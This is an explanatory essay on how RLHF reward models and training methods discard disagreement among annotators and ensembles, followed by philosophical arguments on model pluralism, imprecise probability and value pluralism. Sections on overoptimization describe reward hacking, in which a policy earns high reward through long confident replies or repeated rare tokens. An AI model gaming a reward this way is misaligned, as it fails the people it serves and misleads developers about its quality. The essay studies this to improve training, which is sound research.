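# Keeping disagreement in the reward signals that train AI systems

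## How a training reward is made and where disagreement is lost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of an AI system's outputs to train it. Developers use it mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and mostly for tasks that have no answer key. No formula defines a clear explanation or a kind tone, but people can choose between two replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives every answer a score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to earn high scores.

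People's choices conflict, and so do the scores of different reward models trained on the same choices. But the standard method ends in a scalar reward, a single number for each answer, which puts any two answers in order. Researchers have proposed keeping the conflicting judgments separate for longer, or permanently, for two different reasons. Some worry about reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high measured reward in ways the people who set the reward would not endorse. Disagreement among the judges may be a warning sign of this. Others worry that a single number can leave out people with minority preferences. A method that helps with reward hacking may not help these people, or may even harm them.

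### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF begins with a prompt x and two answers to it, y1 and y2. An annotator, often a paid contractor, marks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The marked answer only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect.

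The developers then fit a reward model r to the comparisons. Their usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties choices to scores:

P(annotator prefers y2 to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

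Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that different reward models may therefore have different zeros, and that the lowest or middle score in a group of models is meaningless until they share one. They address this by adding a term to training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

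In the last step the policy, written π, generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers keep the policy near its starting point with a charge for moving away. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The policy maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

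where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price of distance. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A small β therefore permits strong optimization, and it makes the model almost certain to favour the better-scoring answer even when the difference in score is modest, whether or not that difference is real.

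Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-n, the policy draws n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This also moves the system away from its starting behaviour, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 answers to about 10 for 60,000.

### Overoptimization

A reward model approximates human judgment from limited data, and a policy trained to maximize its score will find the answers it misjudges. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident replies that score well without helping anyone, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk of training. Overoptimization begins when further gains in the learned reward lower true quality. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized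 policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward was never quite the right target.

Finding that point takes more judgments of true quality than anyone wants to pay people for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

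The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened out and fell. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gold score follows d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and on its data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

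In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, to learn how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the KL divergence worth allowing.

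The gold-model design uses one gold model that gives each answer one score, so one answer really is better and every departure from the gold ranking is an error. An experiment with this design can show whether a method reduces reward hacking, but not how the method treats people who want different things, because the setup includes no such people. The many experiments that copy the design share this limit, including most of the early ones on ensembles (groups of reward models that score the same answer).

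### The same spread, two meanings

Suppose ten judges score three answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Eight judges | Two judges | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| B | −2 | +2 | −1.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean ranks A above C and C above B. Whether that is a sensible ranking depends on who the judges are.

The ten scores might come from reward models that were trained on the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds. This is called model disagreement. All ten models predict the same thing, so +2 and −2 cannot both be right. Hahami and colleagues illustrate their argument with a nearly identical case, in which eight reward models give a suspect answer a high score and two flag it. If the two are right that the answer is faulty, a mean of 1.2 rewards a hack.

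Reward models can have nearly the same test accuracy and still disagree about which answer is best. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and their accuracy on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two reward models that differed in the random seed of their initial, general training ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. The reward models' rankings of summaries diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy. The human comparisons did not determine how to score the unusual answers that an optimized policy produces.

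Now suppose the ten judges are people. Eight want a short answer and two want the details. A is short, B is thorough, and C is a compromise that nobody likes much. Nobody has made a mistake, and no further investigation will reveal the "true" score of A. Such human disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these cases by hand. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts did in about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

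The ten scores are the same in both stories, so no calculation on the scores alone, including their mean and variance, can distinguish a fault that two networks detected from a taste that two people hold. We also need to know where the scores came from. Even then, the disagreement may have both causes, since people make mistakes and also have different tastes.

Researchers often have to decide how to interpret disagreement between annotators, sometimes without much comment. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, and they imitate this by flipping a quarter of the gold model's labels. This imitates carelessness fairly well but differences in taste poorly, because a flipped label is wrong by construction, whereas a person who prefers detailed answers will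 probably prefer them again tomorrow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no preference about the pair in front of them and choose only because the task requires it. Part of the measured disagreement would then be neither error about a shared standard nor a difference in values.

### Four points of collapse

Disagreement can disappear in the label, in the reward model, in the rule that combines scores, or in the policy.

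Disagreement is lost in the labels before any network is trained on them. Anthropic's early RLHF work asked annotators to rate their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, and then reduced each rating to a plain choice to train the reward model. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook that almost everyone does the same. Where several annotators have judged one pair, developers commonly keep the majority vote. In the example, eight judges prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so a majority label records a win for A, exactly as it would if all ten had agreed. The released version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

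If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, developers can keep that proportion as a "soft" label of 80% instead of recording only the majority's choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on each kind of label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training on the soft label moves the gap between the two responses' scores toward log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. With the majority label, training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs.

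Even with soft labels, a reward model with a single output can't distinguish a minority who consistently disagree from uncertainty that everyone shares. The gap of 1.4 fits both ten people who would each choose A four times in five and a group of eight who always choose A and two who never do. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, trace the problem to the assumption that one true reward lies behind everyone's choices and the rest is noise. They argue that fitting a reward model to data from people who differ amounts to a vote whose rules nobody chose or can easily inspect.

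Zhang and colleagues examined how reward models score divided pairs. A model trained on aggregated ratings from a 1-to-5 scale scored two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some the other. When a model was trained on every individual judgment instead, its scores were still about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

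A developer who anticipates this may keep ten reward models, or one for each person, so that all ten scores are preserved until a rule combines them. Coste and colleagues try combining them by the mean, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (the variance-penalty rule). A beats C by the mean, but C wins by the lowest score, with 0 against −2 for both of the others. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) estimates a separate reward function for each individual, then offers a family of rules, adjustable from adding up everyone's reward to putting the worst-off person first, that all produce a single number.

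Reinforcement learning raises the probability of some answers at the expense of others, so it needs a single weight for each answer. Suppose ten judges score answers A and B, and eight prefer A while two prefer B. The optimizer can't use the full list of scores until someone decides how to weigh the eight judges against the two. Most methods that keep disagreement therefore only delay combining the scores into one number. The delay is still useful because a later rule can lower A's reward for the spread in its scores, which a majority label would have already discarded.

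Current practice gathers more kinds of judgment than the original method did but combines them at the same stage. Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, define separate criteria for instruction following, expressiveness, creativity and coherence, among others. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model judges each criterion separately and the results are merged into a single number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that methods with several objectives similarly combine them in a weighted sum. Earlier work also discards uncertainty about people's preferences when optimizing the policy, even after modeling it while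 learning the reward, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026).

*GDPO* (2026) shows that adding up the rewards for separate criteria can lose information in GRPO, a popular training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the rest by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's spread. For example, suppose a group has two answers, graded on two yes-or-no criteria. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. After the division, the scores are the same in both cases, so an answer that meets both criteria is reinforced no more strongly than one that meets one.

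The policy is the last place where disagreement is lost. A language model samples its answers from a distribution, so in principle it could give A to some users and B to others. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing such distributions collectively, because always giving one answer to a controversial question is bound to leave out considerations on some side. Training on a single reward pushes the model toward one answer. If A, B and C start out equally likely and the reward is the mean score, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A 72% of the time, C 22% and B 6%. At β = 0.2 it gives A 99.8% of the time and B, which two judges in ten liked best, about six times in a million.

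## Arguments for keeping incompatible models of the facts

When ten reward models give one answer ten different scores, at most one score is right, but there are arguments for keeping all ten instead of looking for the right one or taking the average. Scientists often work for decades with models that contradict one another, and some philosophers defend the practice. Decision theorists have worked out how a person might act on several conflicting estimates without first combining them into one. These arguments are strongest for questions of fact, which better information could in principle settle, whereas conflicts over what is good may have no right answer.

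### What false models agree on

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave a practical reason for using several models at once. A faithful model of evolving populations might need 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and nobody would understand the solution. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists give up generality to predict one population well. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism and hope that the errors cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision and settle for conclusions about whether one quantity rises or falls as another increases.

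Any result from a simplified model might come from the simplification rather than the biology. Levins proposed building several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways, then looking for results that all of them produce. He called such a result a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase comes from old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.

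One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model has two distinct habitats, and each type of organism has a fitness in each. The second has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness to spread over them, and fitness in one environment does not help survival in another. Both ignore genetics, so Levins added a third model, in which one gene with two variants limits the populations that can arise. All three link uncertainty to broader niches. By contrast, the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations follows from a standard growth equation, but adding a term for outside predation can reverse the result. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert this claim as a fact.

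In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves little. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if every model is false, as Levins assumed, a conclusion they share may be false too. Levins answered in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that a useful model is partly true and partly false. In his argument, the models share a core C but make different simplifications. If C implies a result R when combined with each admissible simplification, then C implies R by itself.

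The reply is logically valid, but it has two limits, both of which Levins accepted. Biologists can seldom list every alternative, so they usually learn only that C tends to imply R. Agreement among the models also doesn't support C itself, and evidence for C has to come from observation. Levins's argument therefore supports using incompatible models to find out which parts of a model matter. If someone later proves in general that C implies R, biologists no longer need the other models for that purpose.

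### When the conflict lasts

Some philosophers think science should keep conflicting models permanently. Helen Longino's main example is research on human behaviour, in which geneticists, neuroscientists and social scientists emphasize different causes of the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) places Longino among those who trace such conflicts to the complexity of the world. On this view, researchers should not expect to choose one account or merge them. Stephen Kellert, Longino and Kenneth Waters, who edited a 2006 volume on the subject, reject the idea that science must aim for one complete account of the world.

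Physicists use models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other. One treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, and another treats it as particles that move almost independently. Both give useful predictions, but they can't both describe what the nucleus is like. Pluralists often compare models to maps. A mapmaker includes what the user needs, and users can check each map by finding their way with it. This comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because a road map and a geological map don't contradict each other.

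Lasting conflict between models can have more ordinary explanations than a world that resists a single account. Angela Potochnik attributes persistent differences between approaches in biology to researchers' different interests. In climate science and cosmology, teams spend years building large simulations on their own earlier choices, and the simulations may keep differing for that reason alone. Philip Kitcher defends diversity as a division of labour, in which a scientific community keeps several lines of research open until it finds the right theory. In *Model Pluralism*, Veit (2019) objects that this still treats diversity as something to overcome, and argues that scientists need multiple models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon, even a narrow one.

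Hasok Chang's argument applies whether or not the conflict is permanent. He recommends an "active" pluralism, in which scientists deliberately cultivate several systems of practice in the same field. Tolerating several systems is useful because they produce different valuable results, and letting them interact is useful because some results come only from that interaction. Chang thus draws a research policy from incompatibility, and its merit depends on whether these benefits justify the resources needed to support several programmes.

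Sandra Mitchell thinks that many supposedly rival models are compatible because each describes only part of the phenomenon. For example, physicists, chemists and biologists all model proteins. The physics of atoms and forces constrains but doesn't determine a protein's chemical structure, and the chemistry constrains but doesn't determine its biological function. Researchers can combine the three models for a particular purpose without merging them into one. *How pluralistic is pluralism really?* argues that Mitchell is inconsistent, because she presents this view as a better understanding of science than its rivals while also holding that different understandings of science can be equally warranted. The paper recommends pluralism as a short-term strategy for pursuing a unified understanding.

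Kitcher's and Chang's arguments are the easiest to apply to other fields because they don't depend on a theory of why the conflict exists. They support keeping several models under consideration while research continues, but a person who has to act today still needs to know what to do when the models imply different actions.

### Combining advice instead of beliefs

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022) discusses how to act on several worldviews, a term he uses broadly for scientific paradigms, ideologies, moral theories and other people's perspectives. The usual approach is to average the worldviews' probabilities, weighted by each one's estimated reliability, and act on the result. Ngo thinks this combines the worldviews too early. He would first work out what each one recommends, then combine the recommendations.

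His example is an application to MIT. On the first worldview, you would probably get in and then regret going. On the second, you would almost certainly be rejected, but would love it if you went. The following illustrative numbers show the effect of averaging.

| | Chance of admission | Value of attending | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worldview | 90% | −2 | −1.8 |
| Second worldview | 10% | +10 | +1 |
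| Each column averaged first | 50% | +4 | +2 |

If applying costs 1.5, it is a mistake under either worldview, but blending the two makes it look like a good idea. This happens because averaging the answers to each question separately ignores how they are connected, since admission is worthless under the worldview where it is likely.

Averaging only the final expected values would give −0.4 and avoid this mistake, as Ngo acknowledges, but it requires a common unit of value across worldviews. Multiplying all of one worldview's values by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, yet makes it dominate the average. A worldview on which the stakes are always astronomical would dominate in the same way. Rescaling each worldview's values to the same mean and variance helps, but the result then depends on how finely one divides the options, for instance whether "go to Paris" counts as one plan or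 ten.

Ngo suggests imagining a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate. Delegates receive votes in proportion to the quality of their worldview's past advice, and use more of them on the decisions that matter most to them. The quality of a worldview's advice can differ from the accuracy of its predictions. The maxim "don't believe extreme claims" is nearly always right, but someone who follows it will miss the rare extreme opportunity, and that loss may outweigh the benefit of all the correct dismissals. An overconfident worldview, on the other hand, may still give good advice, because it may rank the options just as a well-calibrated one would.

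Ngo himself raises several difficulties with this approach. Some decisions, such as a choice between left and right, allow no compromise. He expects these to be rare, because most real decisions do allow one, such as splitting a budget. People also have far less evidence about how good a worldview's advice is than about how good its predictions are, since someone may get its advice on a dozen careers but enter only one. And delegates have to understand one another to bargain well, which is the work the approach was supposed to avoid. Ngo answers that rough bargaining over a few decisions still comes more naturally to people than merging whole systems of belief.

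A commenter on the post called the policy approach "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things, so they rarely conflict. When they do, the commenter thought people should examine why each one works and where it might fail. In the commenter's view, averaging probabilities ignores the reasoning behind a worldview, and taking only its advice ignores even more of it.

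Ngo agreed that looking inside a worldview is better when people can do it. He meant his proposal for cases where they mostly can't, such as a disagreement between an environmentalist and a neoliberal who each know little about the other's subject but are confident that the details would support their own side. The commenter replied that limited time is a reason to look for the few constraints that matter most in each worldview, and that people often have to accept that one of two good rules must fail in a particular case without knowing which. Forcing an answer without finding the fault, the commenter argued, would throw information away. Ngo said he was arguing against that too, and the commenter conceded that the two might be in "violent agreement".

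Ngo and the commenter agree that a blended probability can hide an unresolved contradiction. The commenter's advice is better for someone with time to investigate, because a compromise between two recommendations leaves the faulty one in place. Ngo's advice is for when investigation has to stop.

### Belief as a set of probabilities

Decision theorists have a more exact way to keep estimates separate. The standard theory represents a person's uncertainty about rain as one number, say 0.5. The theory of imprecise probability uses a set of probability functions, which might put the chance of rain anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that defenders see such sets as a natural way to avoid some problems with single probabilities, such as that 0.5 can stand for either a coin tossed ten thousand times or a question one knows nothing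 about.

With a set of probabilities, each option has a range of expected values, so choosing the option with the highest expected value is no longer always possible. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several replacement rules, three of which matter most here.

- **Maximality**, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.
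- **E-admissibility**, the rule of the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, on at least one probability in the set.
- **Γ-maximin** selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. (Γ stands for the set of probabilities.) The worst-case rule for ensembles of reward models applies the same idea to scores.

A small bet shows how they differ. You can bet on rain, bet against it, or decline. Either bet wins $12 if you are right and loses $8 if you are wrong. If p is the probability of rain, betting on rain has an expected value of 12p − 8(1 − p) = 20p − 8 dollars, and betting against it has an expected value of 12 − 20p dollars.

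| Option | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | −$2 | $2 | $6 | −$2 |
| Bet against rain | $6 | $2 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Maximality permits all three options. Declining beats the bet on rain when p is below 0.4 and beats the bet against rain when p is above 0.6, so neither bet is better than declining at every p in the range. E-admissibility permits both bets but rules out declining, because at every p at least one of the bets is worth $2 or more. Γ-maximin requires you to decline, because the value of each bet can be as low as −$2.

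So one state of belief leads to three different verdicts, which also depend on the available options. If you may toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, the toss is worth $2 whatever the chance of rain, so declining fails all three tests.

### The case for a single probability

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has a single probability for each claim. To illustrate, suppose a bookmaker tells you that she will offer you the two bets above, first the bet on rain and then immediately the bet against it. You will learn nothing about the weather in between. If you take both, you win one and lose the other, and end up with $4 for certain. If you refuse both, you get nothing.

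Nobody with a single probability p would refuse both bets, because refusing the first makes sense only if p is at most 0.4, and refusing the second only if p is at least 0.6. But if you have a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and consider each bet separately when it comes, maximality and E-admissibility permit you to refuse both, and Γ-maximin requires you to. Elga thinks that a rational person would not pass up the sure $4 in this way, and that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities explains why.

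The obvious repair is to choose a plan for the whole series of bets. Refusing both bets is worth $0 and taking both is worth $4, whatever the chance of rain, so all three rules now forbid refusing both. Γ-maximin even selects the sure $4. But suppose your plan was to refuse the first bet and take the second. Once you have refused the first, it can't affect what you win or lose, so you face the same offer, with the same beliefs, as a passer-by who never heard of it. Since the passer-by may refuse the second bet, Elga sees no good reason why you may not.

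Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. One way to develop this reply is to argue that you and the passer-by are in different positions. You compared the whole plans in advance and ruled out refusing both, because taking both pays $4 more whatever the weather. That gives you a reason to finish the plan you chose, whereas the passer-by had no plan. Critics will object that an option you no longer have shouldn't determine what you choose now. But people who keep to plans often choose this way, and here it keeps them from refusing both, which they could see was worse.

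This reply seems to block Elga's conclusion, but it requires a person with imprecise probabilities to plan over series of choices, whereas someone with a single probability could decide on each bet separately. Defenders of single probabilities can also point to a simpler way of recording weak evidence, which is to keep the 0.5 and note how far new information would move it.

Another objection is that a set of probabilities can become wider whatever an experiment shows, an effect called dilation. For example, suppose you know only that the probability of rain, p, is between 0.3 and 0.7, and you toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the weather. Let M be the claim that the coin and the weather "match", meaning heads with rain or tails without it. Before you look at the coin, the probability of M is exactly 0.5, because 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p. If you then see heads, M is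 true exactly when it rains, so its probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If you see tails, M is true exactly when it stays dry, which gives the same range. You therefore know before looking that either result will make your estimate less precise.

This can affect decisions, as when someone who follows Γ-maximin is offered a bet on M that wins $12 or loses $8. Before the toss is revealed, the bet's expected value is $2, so they accept. After they see the coin, the bet's lowest expected value is −$2, so they refuse. They would therefore pay up to $2 not to look at the coin, which seems strange, since the information is free.

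Pedersen and Wheeler (2014), in *Demystifying Dilation*, trace dilation to dependence between the claim and the observation. It can't happen if you know that the two are independent. In the example they are independent only if the chance of rain is exactly 0.5. If it is 0.7, heads makes a match more likely, and if it is 0.3, less likely. The coin is therefore evidence about M, but you don't know whether heads makes M more or less likely. The sharp 0.5 came from two unknowns that cancelled out, and seeing the coin removes the cancellation. The wider range is therefore a reasonable description of what you know, but paying to avoid seeing the coin is still odd. Like Elga's problem, that oddity arises from deciding afresh at each step under a cautious rule.

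### When agreement is evidence

All these methods depend on the set of models to show what could go wrong. Maximality excludes an option when every probability in the set favours some alternative, and Γ-maximin guards against a loss only if at least one probability in the set makes the loss likely. If every forecast behind the set came from one faulty instrument, the range could be narrow and wrong, and all three rules would recommend the same bad bet. Levins's argument likewise requires the models' false assumptions to be independent.

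Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even prior odds and each model is right 70% of the time. If three models err independently and all say yes, the odds that they are right are 0.7³ to 0.3³, a probability of about 93%. If they always err together, the probability stays at 70%. If they always give the same answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the rest, agreement among the three gives about 76%. With ten models, that last figure falls to about 71%. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, so when all ten do, it is usually on a question where they always give the same answer.

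Philosophers disagree about whether scientific models can ever be independent in the required way. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, compares them with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers and suppliers all read 300 pounds, you probably weigh 300 pounds, because different faults are very unlikely to produce the same reading. Your weight explains why the scales agree, because it causes their readings. Mathematical models aren't connected to the world in this way, so when several models with different false assumptions imply the same result, its truth doesn't explain why they agree, unless there is some further reason to expect these models to be right about it. Harris concludes that in most, if not all, such cases, probabilistic independence can't justify trusting a result because it is robust across models.

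In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) is somewhat more hopeful about robustness analysis. Bycroft takes Orzack and Sober to be asking mainly for some assurance that the models are independent, and thinks that neither Levins nor later defenders provided it. Bycroft draws on experimental science to describe a form of robustness analysis that is fallible but can confirm results. Bycroft expects it to be of limited use for models, and uses fishery biology as the example.

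Reward models are more like Harris's scales than Levins's equations, because they learn from people's choices, which can carry information about which answer was better. But Harris's scales came from different manufacturers. Ten reward models that are trained on the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds are more like ten scales from one manufacturer, which could all share the same faults.

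## Arguments over keeping incompatible rankings of what is good

Some people want short answers and others want thorough ones, and better data may never settle that conflict. The case for keeping their rankings separate therefore needs a different basis from the case for keeping rival models of the facts. Some philosophers base it on the nature of value. Their opponents reply that anyone who acts consistently will end up with a single scale, whatever they believe about value.

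### Values with no common measure

Value pluralists believe there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality and happiness, that don't derive from a deeper one, while monists believe there is only one basic value. Many utilitarians, for example, think friendship and knowledge matter only because they add to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes pluralism from relativism, since a pluralist need not think all systems of values are equally true.

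Pluralists often appeal to regret. Someone who gives up music to become a doctor may have chosen correctly and still have good reason to miss the music. This is hard to explain if medicine offered more of the same good. Monists answer that one good can come in different forms or go to different people. Thomas Hurka's example is a choice between ten units of pleasure for one person and five for another. Ten is better, but the second person gets nothing, and one can reasonably regret that. Regret therefore fits both views, and monists add that theirs is simpler.

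Ruth Chang separates incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Only incomparability prevents a complete ranking. Most people would rank a lifelong friendship above a good lunch without having a unit that measures both, so incommensurable things can still be comparable.

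Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty and equality conflict at the deepest level and that reason sometimes can't settle the conflict. Joseph Raz thought that reasons often only make several options eligible, and a person then simply chooses among them, as one might choose between a banana and a pear. An objection in the encyclopedia is that this is plausible for fruit but looks arbitrary in a moral choice. Chang thinks people compare different values using a more comprehensive value that includes them both. Critics ask what determines the weights inside this "covering value", and whether it is just the single value that monists believe in.

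Improving one option slightly can show whether two options are equal. Suppose you can't choose between two jobs. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year would make either one the better job. If you are still undecided after the raise, they weren't equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such a pair a preferential gap. Its example is choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The test has a weakness, however, because you would also stay undecided if one job were better but you didn't know which.

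### Ranking only what everyone agrees on

The economist Amartya Sen suggested a way to use several rankings without weighing them against each other. His method ranks one option above another only if all the rankings do, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. The result is called a partial order because it may leave some pairs undecided. Sen used this method in work on inequality, where different measures can give different answers about which of two countries is more unequal.

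In the ten-judge example, eight judges rank the short answer A first, the compromise C second and the thorough answer B third. The other two have the reverse order. The two groups disagree about every pair, so Sen's device ranks none of the three answers above another. It can still reject a plainly worse answer. If D is the same as A except for an error that all ten judges dislike, the device ranks D below A.

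Unanimity also becomes rarer as more people are included. If each person independently has a 95% chance of preferring X to Y, ten people will all prefer X about 60% of the time, and a hundred will about 0.6% of the time. Annotators make careless mistakes as well, so strict unanimity would leave most pairs in a large dataset unranked. Developers would need to relax the rule, for instance by requiring agreement between groups rather than individuals. They would also need a way to choose among the unranked answers, because reinforcement learning has to give every answer a weight.

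### The case for a single utility function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet four conditions, called axioms, acts as if maximizing the average of a single number, called utility. The axioms apply to gambles as well as to guaranteed outcomes. In the table, p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in the independence axiom, but it can also be 0 or 1 in the continuity axiom.

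| Axiom | Requirement | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both | Pluralists who think some options are incomparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Few people, for one person's considered preferences |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C" | People who care about risk, or about the fairness of the gamble itself |
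| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | People who give one value absolute priority over another |

Conversely, anyone who maximizes average utility satisfies all four axioms. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Most pluralists object to completeness, the axiom that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that being indifferent between an apple and a banana satisfies the axiom, but having neither a preference nor indifference between justice and mercy violates it. Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness in 1962. With suitable versions of the other axioms, a single person then has a set of utility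 functions instead of one and, as in Sen's device, prefers A to B when every function in the set assigns A a higher value.

The main argument for completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Suppose you have an offer of job A and can't compare it with job B. You swap A for B, since you don't consider B worse. Someone then offers you A−, which is job A with $100 less pay. You can't compare A− with B either, so you swap again. You now have a worse version of the job you started with. Johan Gustafsson uses a money pump to defend completeness and then uses completeness to argue for the other three axioms.

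Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley's reply that you should never accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. You may swap A for B, but you must then refuse A− because it is worse than A. Sami Petersen has formalized this rule and shown that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The reply rejects Gustafsson's assumption that choices should depend only on what is still available. That assumption was also at issue in Elga's argument about the two bets on rain.

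The reply seems to show that consistent people can have incomplete preferences. The money pump argument was already weak, because your preferences didn't require you to make either trade. But the rule has a drawback, since a person who follows it has to remember past offers. Two people with the same values and the same job B may also respond differently to A−, because only one of them once turned down A.

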